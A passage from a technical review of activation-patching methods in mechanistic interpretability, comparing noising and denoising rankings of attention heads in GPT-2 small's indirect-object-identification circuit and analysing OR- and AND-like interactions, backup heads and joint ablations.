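| 10.0 | Name-mover | +0.821 (3) | +0.378 (10) | +0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup name-mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | +0.368 |
| 9.0 | Backup name-mover | +0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | +0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | −1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | −1.062 |
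| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | −0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | −0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | −0.365 |

Head 9.6, also a name-mover, is a more serious case than 9.9 because noising it improves the model's score. Anyone who had only the noising results would list it among the most harmful heads in the model.

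Head 8.6 is the reverse. Noising it does more damage than noising any other head, while denoising it has almost no effect.

### How the rankings fail

Denoising and noising each rank a different part of the circuit too low. Denoising ranks the four backup heads that behave like name-movers between 4 and 12, while noising ranks them between 15 and 128. Under noising, three of the four are still in the top 26, the size of the published circuit, and only head 9.0 drops far below that.

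Denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks them between 19th and 139th, with only head 5.5 in the top 26. The ABC prompts help explain this. If an experimenter restores head 5.5 in a run on "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", the head signals a repeated name, but the name-movers can still copy only Gary, Nora and Naomi. The difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" can hardly change, because the signal is useful only if those names are also in the prompt.

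The top 26 heads in the noising ranking include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads, and the top 26 in the denoising ranking include 14. Together they include 23. The other three are the two negative name-movers and backup head 11.2, which also favours the wrong name. All three are at the bottom of both rankings, so a researcher who ranked heads by the absolute size of their effect would notice them. That would also move head 9.6 from rank 142 to rank 9 under noising, although its effect would still have the wrong sign.

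These are averages, and the effects vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average effect. A head's average rank is therefore weak evidence of its role on any one prompt.

### Mueller's argument about causes

Mueller (2024) had already argued in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that such failures follow from the idea of causation behind patching. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, an event depends on a cause if it happens when the cause does and would not have happened without it. Ablation tests the second condition. Mueller identifies two problems with this account.

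An effect is overdetermined when two causes are each enough to produce it, as when two soldiers shoot at once. The effect then doesn't depend on either cause individually. Mueller expects this to be common in neural networks because a layer has many neurons acting at the same time, some with similar effects. Researchers can also remove many of a network's weights without losing much performance, which suggests that the network has spare capacity.

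Two components with different functions can overdetermine a result. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a neuron that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions, the two detectors may always fire together, so that ablating either one alone changes little. More varied questions would make one fire without the other. Whether two components form an OR gate can therefore depend on the dataset as well as the model.

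Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, in which one cause acts first and prevents the other from having an effect. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have. Backup heads fit this pattern. Mueller expects single ablations to find the main component but miss the backup, which holds only if the backup compensates incompletely. If it compensates fully, ablating the main component doesn't change the output either, just as the bottle still breaks if Suzy doesn't throw.

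Dependence is not transitive. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, one attention head can change what a second head does, and the second can change the output, without the first having any net effect on the output.

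If B depends on A and C depends on B, then C also depends on A when every path from A to C passes through B and A can set B to any of its possible values. Mueller thinks single heads, neurons or features rarely meet these conditions, because a transformer has many parallel paths. The entire residual stream at a given layer is such a bottleneck, but it is too large a unit to explain much.

Mueller illustrates the practical problem with a circuit from Marks and colleagues. They had found a feature in Pythia-70M that promotes the next item in a numbered list, but their circuit contained nothing that fed into it. Mueller reran their method, scoring components by their effect on that feature's activation instead of on the model's output. This revealed a chain in which features in the first layer detect particular numbers, features in the next detect sequences of numbers, and features in the one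 after that detect increasing sequences. Other features track the commas between list items. Many of these features were absent from the original circuit because their effects on the final output were too small.

The components that single ablations miss aren't random, which weakens an objection Mueller considers, that missing a few is acceptable. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will hide those kinds in particular. Another objection is that effects vary in size, so a partly redundant component still shows a partial effect. Mueller replies that most methods then apply a cutoff and treat small effects as absent.

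### "This head is not involved"

Researchers often infer that a head is dispensable if corrupting it (noising) barely changes the output. *HydraHead* (2026), a paper on combining types of attention in one model, makes this inference. The inference fails if the head is one input to an OR gate, because the other input is enough to preserve the output.

Denoising the same head is the first further run to try. If the score rises, the head can contribute, regardless of the noising result. This takes one extra run per head and would have corrected the conclusion about head 9.6. Denoising can still miss a head that also needs some other clean signal.

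A more direct test is to remove the components that might be compensating for the head and then ablate the head again. Gong and colleagues removed the three name-mover heads of GPT-2 small, which lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. They then measured how much more each remaining head mattered than in the intact model. The test requires knowing which components to remove, so it works best after an initial search has found some of the circuit.

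A null result can also have a different cause. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes two toy networks in which ablating a component leaves the output unchanged. In one, a later component supplies whatever is missing. In the other, a later component always cancels what the first one wrote, so the first component has no net effect on the output. Ablating both components distinguishes the two cases, because the output changes only in the first network.

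To catch the kind of component in Mueller's example, researchers also need to measure effects on something other than the final output. They can noise the head and record whether a later head's attention or a later feature's activation changes.

Even all these runs can't fully establish that a head is uninvolved. Wang and colleagues count a head as part of their circuit if removing it has an effect once at least one set of other heads has been removed. For most heads, that set was the rest of the head's own group. Each of the 26 heads passed, with an effect of at least 1 percent of the original logit difference. One such set is enough to show that a head is involved, but to rule a head out, a researcher would have to test every set of the other 143 heads, about 10⁴³ in total. A researcher can defend a narrower claim, for example that the head has no measurable effect on this score, either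 alone or after the name-movers are removed.

### "This head is necessary"

The usual evidence that a head is necessary is a large noising effect. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score AI outputs during training, simply pairs noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency. Inferring necessity from a large noising effect is safer than the previous inference because such an effect rules out a full OR gate between the head and the rest of the model, but it can still go wrong in two ways.

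In an additive group, losing any member reduces performance without ending the behaviour. Noising head 8.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.214, about a third of GPT-2 small's usual value on the task. The right name still gets the higher logit on average, so the head is important but not strictly necessary. Reporting the drop as a share of the total gap between the clean and corrupted prompts avoids implying that the head is necessary. Noising the other members as well then shows whether the shares add up.

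A head can also be necessary only because another component is harmful. Suppose head B pushes towards the wrong answer and head A cancels it. Ablating A alone breaks the behaviour, but ablating B alone or both heads together does not. Measured on damage, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 = −1, the same as for an AND gate. Noising A together with each component it might be opposing distinguishes the two cases, because joint noising does full damage with an AND gate and none here.

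A head can also be necessary without producing the answer. Heads 5.5 and 8.6 are among the most damaging to lose, but neither restores the answer when it is the only clean head. Noising shows that the model depends on the information they supply, but showing where that information goes requires path patching.

### "This head is sufficient"

If patching a head restores the behaviour in a corrupted run, that head is sufficient only when the rest of the model is also running. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) states that recovery after patching a set of heads is an effect within the full model and doesn't prove that those heads could do the task by themselves.

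Denoising can miss an AND gate when the clean and corrupted prompts share one of the gate's inputs. Suppose the behaviour needs both a clean output from head A and a signal from head C that the next word should be a name. If the corrupted prompt has the same sentence structure, C gives that signal in both runs, so restoring A alone brings the behaviour back and the results don't show that C is needed. To test for this, a researcher can restore A in a run on a corrupted prompt that removes more of the shared information, or keep A and ablate everything else.

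Conversely, a component can be sufficient for a behavior without the model depending on it. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) gives an example from a small trained transformer. On the copy-last task, giving the second attention layer clean inputs in a corrupted run restored full accuracy. Yet ablating that layer in a normal run left performance largely intact, because the first attention layer had already written the answer into the residual stream. A model trained under a different, balanced regime had no such alternative route. In the first model, the second layer is sufficient but not necessary, as we expect of one input to an OR gate. Noising the layer reveals that it is not necessary.

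A pair of components can even look like an OR gate when their effects simply add. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, constructs cases in which patching any one component flips the model's decision but ablating any one doesn't, with no component compensating for another. To see how this can happen, suppose that the answer is right whenever the score is positive. A constant contributes 0.5, and two components each contribute +1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one:

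| Intervention | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None, clean prompt | 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 | Right |
| Zero one component, clean prompt | 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5 | Right |
| Noise one component | 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5 | Right |
| None, corrupted prompt | 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5 | Wrong |
| Zero one component, corrupted prompt | 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5 | Wrong |
| Denoise one component | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 | Right |

The two components appear to have an OR dependency if we record only the model's decision, because each is sufficient for it and neither is necessary. Recording the score instead shows that their effects add, since noising or denoising a component changes the score by 2 and the interaction is zero.

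### "These are the heads that matter"

A list of the top-ranked heads combines all the errors above. The list tends to omit members of OR gates if the ranking comes from noising, and members of AND gates if it comes from denoising.

The check that needs the least compute is to rank the heads in both patching directions and compare the rankings. For GPT-2 small, this takes 288 patched runs per prompt pair, plus one clean run and one corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing the direction based on the suspected gate. Mueller extends the idea to cases without matched prompts, where a researcher would keep a component if ablating it harms the behaviour or if artificially activating it produces the behaviour.

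A drawback of combining the two lists is that the result includes every head from outside the published circuit that appears in either one. On the IOI task, the top 26 heads under noising include 7 such heads, and the top 26 under denoising include 12. The combined list therefore has between 35 and 42 heads, of which 23 belong to the circuit. Some of the others may be real components that Wang and colleagues overlooked, but single patches can't determine whether they are.

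The next check is to noise the whole list in one run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint damage equals the sum of the single damages plus the interactions within every subset of two or more heads. If the joint damage is far from the sum, the individual scores don't describe how the list works as a group. They can also fail to describe it when the joint damage is close to the sum, because positive and negative interactions can cancel. Noising everything *outside* the list tests whether the researcher has left out something the behaviour needs, although it can miss a spare route, as with the faithful but incomplete circuits described earlier. Some discovery methods score sets from the start instead of ranking heads individually.

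### When single patches are reliable

Backup is usually partial, and this is the main defence of patching one component at a time. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts. They ablated one layer at a time and measured how the later layers changed their direct contributions to the model's top answer. When they removed an attention layer, another attention layer often contributed more, while late MLP layers that normally push the top answer down pushed less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70 percent of the loss, the figure that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. (The model had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair, as Wang and colleagues had suspected.)

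The remaining 30 percent is often enough to detect a component. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that important heads will usually still stand out, and McGrath and colleagues expect automated ablation methods to retain some signal for the same reason. But the 70 percent figure is for layers, and individual heads can lose much more of their effect. Of the three IOI name-movers, head 10.0 keeps 46 percent of its denoising effect under noising, head 9.9 keeps 11 percent, and head 9.6 has an effect with the wrong sign. McGrath and colleagues also warn that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, in which case ablation would most understate the effects of the components that matter most.

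Full simultaneous redundancy may also be rare. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so that each makes a measurable contribution. Single patches can find components that contribute in this way.

They also work well where interactions are close to zero, and researchers can check for this by comparing the two rankings. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did so with a rank correlation, where 1 means that noising and denoising put the heads in the same order:

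| Task and model | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, GPT-2 small | One gendered word changes | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | The starting year changes to one ending in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | ABC prompts replace all the names | 0.509 |
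| IOI, GPT-2 medium | ABC prompts replace all the names | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 XL | The starting year changes to one ending in 01 | 0.10 |

The researcher's choice of direction hardly matters for subject-verb agreement. This is consistent with the earlier result that similar prompts produce small interactions. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually shifted six IOI heads from their clean outputs to their corrupted ones, the interactions grew roughly in proportion to how far the heads were shifted.

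Agreement between the rankings is weaker evidence than it appears. The two IOI rankings nearly match when the corrupted prompts swap the names, but only because patching with these prompts misses part of the circuit, including all four induction heads. This is one reason to repeat a sweep with more than one kind of corrupted prompt.

A near-zero interaction for a single head can also be misleading, because it combines the head's relations with everything else. Backup head 11.2 has an interaction of −0.002 with its bypass, and both noising and denoising show it hurting performance by about 0.36. But when the three name-movers are removed, it improves performance by 0.24.

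## Joint ablations of attention heads

Researchers can find relations like the one between head 11.2 and the name-movers only by ablating particular pairs and groups of heads. Most published measurements come from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where researchers can use the heads' known roles to predict which pairs form gates.

### S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed them

The S-inhibition heads pass on a signal that earlier heads produce, so pairs with one head from each stage should form chains and have negative interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 such pairs, combining the four S-inhibition heads with the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. They noised the heads with ABC prompts over 1,000 prompt pairs. Every interaction was negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero.

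The table gives the values for four of the nine early heads. The last two columns are for the negative name-movers, which behave differently.

| S-inhibition head | 3.0 (duplicate-token) | 4.11 (previous-token) | 5.5 (induction) | 6.9 (induction) | 10.7 (negative) | 11.10 (negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | −0.064 | −0.037 | −0.067 | −0.025 | +0.173 | +0.112 |
| 7.9 | −0.099 | −0.127 | −0.240 | −0.131 | +0.366 | +0.249 |
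| 8.6 | −0.167 | −0.252 | −0.503 | −0.295 | +0.630 | +0.420 |
| 8.10 | −0.116 | −0.079 | −0.203 | −0.069 | +0.447 | +0.220 |

Some pairs with small interaction values are close to full AND gates. The interaction can be no larger in magnitude than the damage from ablating the less important head alone, which is 0.106 for induction head 5.8. Its interaction with head 8.6 is −0.087, or 82 percent of the maximum, so head 5.8 hardly matters once head 8.6 is ablated. By the same measure, head 6.9 reaches 67 percent with head 8.6, head 4.11 reaches 56 percent, and head 5.5 reaches 46 percent despite having the largest raw value. Duplicate-token head 3.0 reaches 31 percent because its dependence is spread more evenly over the four S-inhibition heads.

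The pair values can't be added to predict the effect of ablating all four S-inhibition heads. For head 6.9 they sum to −0.520, but ablating that head alone does only 0.443 of damage. The four pairs probably overlap, so that part of what head 6.9 loses without 8.6 is the same as what it loses without 7.9. If they didn't overlap, the sum would mean that head 6.9 harms the model once the S-inhibition heads are ablated. Ablating head 6.9 together with all four would settle this.

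This is strong evidence for a chain by the standards of the field. All 36 signs match a prediction from earlier work, and the original study had already traced the connections with path patching. But the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of corrupted prompt. Prompts that only swap the two names would probably give much smaller interactions.

### Harm that depends on other heads

All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name-mover have positive interactions. As with heads 8.6 and 10.7 above, this is because the negative name-mover's harm depends on S-inhibition, not because the pairs are OR gates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating head 8.6 also halves the harm from head 11.10, from 0.83 to 0.41. The negative name-movers, like the ordinary ones, probably need the S-inhibition signal to single out "Mary", so they push the "Mary" logit down less without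 it.

Head 10.7's effect depends even more on the name-movers. Ablating it raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 when all three name-movers are also ablated. The interaction is therefore about +1.52, more than twice that of any labelled backup head.

### Backup heads one at a time

The backup name-movers are the standard example of an OR gate in a language model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how each of the eight backups interacts with name-mover 9.9 alone and with all three name-movers as a group.

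| Backup head | Behaviour in the original study | Damage when ablated alone | Interaction with 9.9 | Interaction with all three name-movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name-mover | +0.113 | +0.050 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Like a name-mover | +0.110 | +0.008 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Like a name-mover | −0.024 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Like a name-mover | +0.177 | +0.060 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | +0.052 | +0.146 | +0.260 |
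| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.045 | +0.017 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | Attends mainly to "John" | +0.336 | +0.040 | +0.028 |
| 11.2 | Attends mainly to "John" | −0.359 | +0.008 | +0.596 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name-movers, 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, show almost no backup behaviour. They matter about as much after the name-movers are ablated as before. The architecture partly explains this for head 9.0, which is in the same layer as name-movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before 10.0, so ablating any of them can't change its output. Heads 10.10 and 10.1 could respond to the ablation of 9.6 and 9.9, but on this measure they don't.

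This is surprising because all three heads have OR-like interactions with the rest of the model, as large as +0.368 for head 10.10. Something else in the model must overlap with what they do, but these measurements don't identify it. Resembling a name-mover and having an OR-like score are therefore poor evidence that a head covers for the name-movers in particular.

The two heads with the largest interactions, 11.2 and 10.2, don't behave like name-movers in the intact model. Head 11.2's interaction with head 9.9 alone is only +0.008, and its large interaction appears only when all three name-movers are ablated. Head 10.10 has a small positive interaction with 9.9 that disappears when all three are ablated. An experimenter who tested only pairs would have ranked 10.10 above 11.2 as a backup.

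### Backup heads as a group

Gong and colleagues ablated the same heads in groups in their work on conditional co-ablation, a method of searching for backups. They replaced the heads' outputs with zeros and averaged the results over four samples of prompts. The intact model had a logit difference of 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate damages | Damage when removed together |
|---|---|---|
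| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint damage from all 11 is nearly twice the sum of the separate damages, while random groups of the same size were roughly additive. If we treat the name-movers as one component and the backups as another, the interaction is

1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72

This is a little over half of the +1.30 that a full OR gate with the same joint damage would give. Removing the backups does 0.30 of damage when the name-movers are intact and 1.02 when they have also been removed.

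The interaction doesn't show which group is the backup, and in the intact model the two are almost equally dispensable. The labels rest on what each group writes directly to the logits, which Gong and colleagues also measured:

| Direct contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name-movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

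When the name-movers are ablated, the direct contributions of the eight backups rise by a total of 1.11. Those of the other 133 heads rise by 1.16, mostly because these heads stop opposing the right answer. The backups therefore make up only about half of the recovery in direct contributions, so it is misleading to say that they take over from the name-movers. Head 10.7 probably accounts for much of the rest, given its large interaction with the name-movers.

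To test whether the backups' response affects the behaviour, Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so the backups contributed their usual amount but couldn't increase it. The logit difference fell by 0.57 ± 0.09 more than it did when only the name-movers were removed. This is the most direct evidence that the backups compensate, because the experiment blocks only the change in their output.

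The compensation is gradual. When Gong and colleagues scaled the name-movers' outputs down in steps of a quarter, the average extra damage from ablating one backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. With a sharp-threshold logical gate, the damage would stay constant up to some point and then jump. The backups act more like partly redundant components whose importance grows in proportion to the missing name-mover output.

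The 11 heads also do not form a complete set of alternatives. Removing all of them leaves about half of the logit difference, and the model still ranks the right name above the wrong one on 71 percent of prompts.

### Reconciling the two sets of results

The group's interaction of +0.72 is compatible with near-zero values for several of its members, because a group can have a large interaction when only some of its members contribute to it. In the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the eight separate interactions with the name-movers add up to about +1.06, and heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for four fifths of that. Both papers therefore find a positive total. The near-zero values do conflict with the label "backup", which is used for heads that don't compensate as well as heads that do.

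The backups may also overlap. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing one backup after the name-movers are gone causes an average drop of 0.102, which would add up to about 0.82 for eight. Removing all eight together causes a drop of 1.02. The difference of 0.20 suggests that some backups compensate for others, which tests of one backup at a time would not detect.

The ablations also differ in ways that could change individual heads' results. Zeroing a name-mover removes its output, while noising it with an ABC prompt makes it promote a name that isn't in the sentence, such as "Gary". Later heads may react differently to that false signal than to a missing one. The positions ablated could matter too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched heads at every position in their whole-circuit tests, whereas Gong and colleagues read the logits at the final position and don't specify where they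 zeroed the heads.

Gong and colleagues publish a map of pairwise interactions in which the name-movers and backups form a strong block. The map shows only the size of each interaction, not its sign, so readers can't use it to tell a backup from a head that becomes less important. Measuring the signed interactions of each of the eight heads under both kinds of ablation, at the same positions, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method. Until then, head 10.2 is the best candidate for a partial backup. Head 11.2 has a larger interaction, but it is a "harmful head" in the intact model and acts as a "backup" only after the name-movers are ablated.

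### Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating every head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also treated the 26 circuit heads as one component and the other 118 as another. They noised each set at all positions with ABC prompts:

| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 ± 0.08 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 ± 0.14 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 ± 0.15 |

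Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This was true on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts don't explain it. The interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52 ± 0.08, which matches the joint damage minus the sum of the two separate damages, apart from rounding.

When all the attention heads carry information from an ABC prompt, no information about "Mary" or "John" can reach the end of the sentence, so the model should give the two names equal logits on average. A fall of 3.68 is therefore roughly the whole logit difference. A fall of 4.75 reverses the difference, leaving the logit for "John" about 1.1 higher than the logit for "Mary".

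The heads outside the circuit cause this preference. While the circuit works, ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. Once the circuit is gone, ablating them *raises* it by 1.08, so they push towards the wrong name. The interaction is the change between these two effects:

−1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52

One plausible reason for the change is that "John" appears twice in the prompt. Heads that copy names indiscriminately would favour it unless the circuit gave them a direct or indirect signal about which name to avoid.

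The interaction is closer to the "both or neither" case than to an AND gate, because removing one component does damage that removing the other partly undoes. An AND gate would normally also give a negative value, but not one this large. If the outside heads only needed the circuit, they would become useless without it, and the interaction could go no lower than −1.44. The remaining −1.08 arises because the outside heads become harmful when the circuit is removed.

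This matters for the completeness test that ablates a whole circuit and compares the result with a fully ablated model. Ablating the IOI circuit takes performance below that of the fully ablated model, but the excess damage comes from heads outside the circuit that are still active, so the low performance does not by itself show that the circuit is complete. In the same measurements, the circuit alone keeps (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68, or about 61 percent, of the gap between the intact and fully ablated models. This faithfulness is lower than the original 87 percent, which is consistent with the earlier finding that resample ablation gives lower scores than mean ablation.

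### Every subset of ten heads

Pair tests on the intact model show how two heads interact when all the others are active. Aghilar and colleagues tested how the interaction changes when some of the others are ablated. They chose ten IOI heads: the three name-movers, the four S-inhibition heads, induction head 5.5, duplicate-token head 3.0 and previous-token head 4.11. They measured the logit difference for all 1,024 subsets of these heads, keeping the heads in each subset active and mean-ablating the rest of the ten. They averaged each measurement over 30 prompts and repeated the experiment with five samples of prompts.

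For heads A and B and a set C of other active heads, their pair score is

P(C, A and B) − P(C, A) − P(C, B) + P(C)

where P is the logit difference with the listed heads active. This is the interaction on performance, so a positive score is AND-like. (The sign would be the same if the subsets listed the ablated heads, because that only swaps the first and last terms and the middle two.) With ten heads, each pair has 256 possible sets C. Aghilar and colleagues call the largest positive score a pair's synergy and the size of its most negative score its redundancy, so one pair can have both.

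| Pairs | Number | Average synergy (AND-like) | Average redundancy (OR-like) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Previous-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.132 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two name-movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
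| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Name-mover and S-inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 |

The zeros and near-zeros in this table are more informative than the large values, because taking the largest of 256 noisy scores tends to exaggerate an interaction. A redundancy of 0.000 means the pair was not noticeably OR-like in any context. The early heads and the S-inhibition heads are therefore AND-like whichever of the other eight heads are active. This result, from a different kind of ablation, supports the 36 negative interactions in the intact model.

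Heads 3.0 and 5.5 form the clearest OR-like pair. In the published circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads produce the same signal by different routes, so we would expect an OR gate. However, this evidence comes from a single pair. The result was no longer clear when Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads, where the 12 pairs combining these two types averaged 0.198 for synergy and 0.244 for redundancy.

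The results for pairs of heads with the same role are harder to use because the text and the tables disagree. Aghilar and colleagues describe these pairs as mainly redundant, but in the tables both name-mover and S-inhibition pairs have more synergy than redundancy. They also give the strongest AND-like pair, heads 5.5 and 7.3, a net score of about 0.19, although the average for its type is 0.38. The tables are the better guide, but the discrepancies are a reason to wait for a replication before relying on any one value.

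### Why head 9.9 looks like both kinds of gate

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a strongly OR-like interaction of +2.281 between name-mover 9.9 and the rest of the model. In the ten-head experiment, however, the head looks AND-like, with a synergy of 0.586 and a redundancy of 0.219. Adding it changes the logit difference by −0.05 when the other nine heads are ablated and by +0.53 in the most favourable context.

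The experiments restore the head in different ways. Denoising pastes in the output that head 9.9 produced on the clean prompt, where the S-inhibition heads had directed its attention to "Mary". That output contains the right answer regardless of what those heads do in the corrupted run. Aghilar and colleagues instead let the head compute its output from the input it receives. When the S-inhibition heads are ablated, the head lacks information about which name to copy and contributes almost nothing.

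Head 9.9 can therefore be part of an AND structure with the heads that feed it and an OR structure with components that do similar work. The structure an experiment finds depends on whether the intervention fixes the head's output or lets it respond. The contrast is larger in the 26-head extension, where adding head 9.9 to a set with no other active heads lowers the logit difference by 0.53, and adding it in the best context raises the logit difference by 2.04.

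(By their definition, the score for one head measures what it adds when the others are ablated. Aghilar and colleagues equate this with the usual effect of ablating one head in an otherwise intact model, which is a different quantity.)

The "redundancy" label is also misleading for head 9.6, because most of the head's score reflects harm. Its redundancy is 1.368, the highest of the ten, but it adds 0.15 by itself and −1.21 in the least favourable context. If another head merely made it unnecessary, its contribution would fall only to zero. The harm is consistent with the finding that noising head 9.6 improves the intact model. Aghilar and colleagues link the high redundancy to backup behaviour, but the original study lists the head as one of the three main name-movers rather than a backup.

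The same caution applies to negative name-movers in the 26-head extension. Their pairs with S-inhibition heads have an average net redundancy of 0.877, which is positive, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for all eight pairs. This is again because the harm done by the negative name-movers depends on the S-inhibition heads. With none of the other 25 heads active, the negative name-movers raise the logit difference by more than 1, probably because without S-inhibition they mostly lower the logit of "John".

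The extension only partly replicates work on the published circuit. It leaves out backup heads 9.7, 10.2 and 11.9 and includes three heads that aren't among the original 26. Of the omitted heads, 10.2 is the best candidate for a partial backup. Testing every subset of 26 heads is impractical, so an unsampled context could give a more extreme value.

### Induction heads in other models

Outside the IOI task, researchers have mostly ablated groups of heads without doing all the runs needed to identify a gate. Several of these studies concern induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it.

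In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; not the first author of the IOI study) looked for groups of heads without running the model on any task. The method compares the directions in which one component writes to the residual stream with the directions from which another reads. It links heads with unusually strong matches, then uses a standard clustering algorithm to sort the linked heads into communities. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contained all five heads that Wang had separately identified as induction heads from their behaviour.

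To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The model can predict the second block only by copying, so the fall in its prediction error from the first block to the second measures induction. Mean-ablating heads had these effects:

| Heads ablated | Share of the induction measure lost |
|---|---|
| The 5 induction heads | 60.8% |
| The community of 30 | 94.7% |
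| Random groups with the same number of heads in each layer | 1.9% (median of five) |

Wang concludes that the other 25 heads, which do little individually, hold redundant machinery. The figures allow that reading but don't establish it. They show that ablating the 25 heads costs another 33.9 percentage points once the induction heads are gone. The interaction between the two sets is therefore

94.7 − 60.8 − D(25) = 33.9 − D(25)

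where D(25) is the percentage lost when only the 25 heads are ablated. If that loss is near zero, the sets are OR-like. If it is 33.9, they are additive, and if it is larger, they are AND-like. The last case is quite possible, because some of the 25 may supply information that the induction heads need.

Small individual effects don't settle the question either. If 25 independent heads each contributed 1.4 points, ablating any one of them would have little effect, but together they would account for the whole difference. One more run, with only the 25 heads ablated, would distinguish these cases.

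The result for the whole community is better supported, because Wang repeated the ablation in six models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. In the larger models, however, a community can include more than half of the heads in a layer, so the replication shows that large groups of linked heads perform induction but shows less about how the heads in a group depend on one another.

Gong and colleagues tested induction in eight models from six families, including Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with the ten other heads whose effects grew most when those four were absent. This did between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much damage as removing the four with ten random heads.

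That comparison shows that the ten chosen heads matter to the task after the induction heads are removed, but not that they matter more than they did in the intact model. The score is the total damage and doesn't subtract the effect the ten heads have in the intact model, so important heads whose effects add would produce the same kind of result as an OR gate. In three of the eight models, choosing the ten heads with the largest separate effects did more damage than choosing likely backups.

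### Attention heads and MLP units in medical models

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, the study of medical language models described earlier, comes closer to a gate test because it includes the separate ablations as well as the joint one.

The separate effects in AlphaMed-8B total about 7.6, against a joint effect of 5.8. How close this AND-like result is to a full AND gate depends on how the 7.6 divides between the set of heads and the set of MLP units. If one set accounted for 5.8 and the other for 1.8, ablating the second set would add nothing once the first was ablated, which is a full AND relation. If each accounted for 3.8, the interaction would be a little under half of the maximum. Even a full AND relation between the two sets wouldn't identify a particular head and a particular unit that need each other. The effect could come from one strong pair or many weak ones, and positive interactions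 between some pairs could be hidden in the total.

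## Gates with more than two inputs

Totals for large sets can hide what individual pairs do, but pair tests can miss gates with more than two inputs. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to produce a behaviour. Ablating one or two of them has no effect, so all the single and pair tests give zero, just as they would for three heads that don't contribute to the behaviour. Only ablating all three at once reveals the OR gate.

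The IOI circuit may contain a gate with more than two inputs. Head 11.2 interacts strongly with the three name-movers as a group but hardly at all with head 9.9, which is one of them. The difference could come from head 11.2's pairwise interactions with the other two name-movers or from dependencies among larger sets of heads, and the published figures don't separate these.

### Interactions among three components

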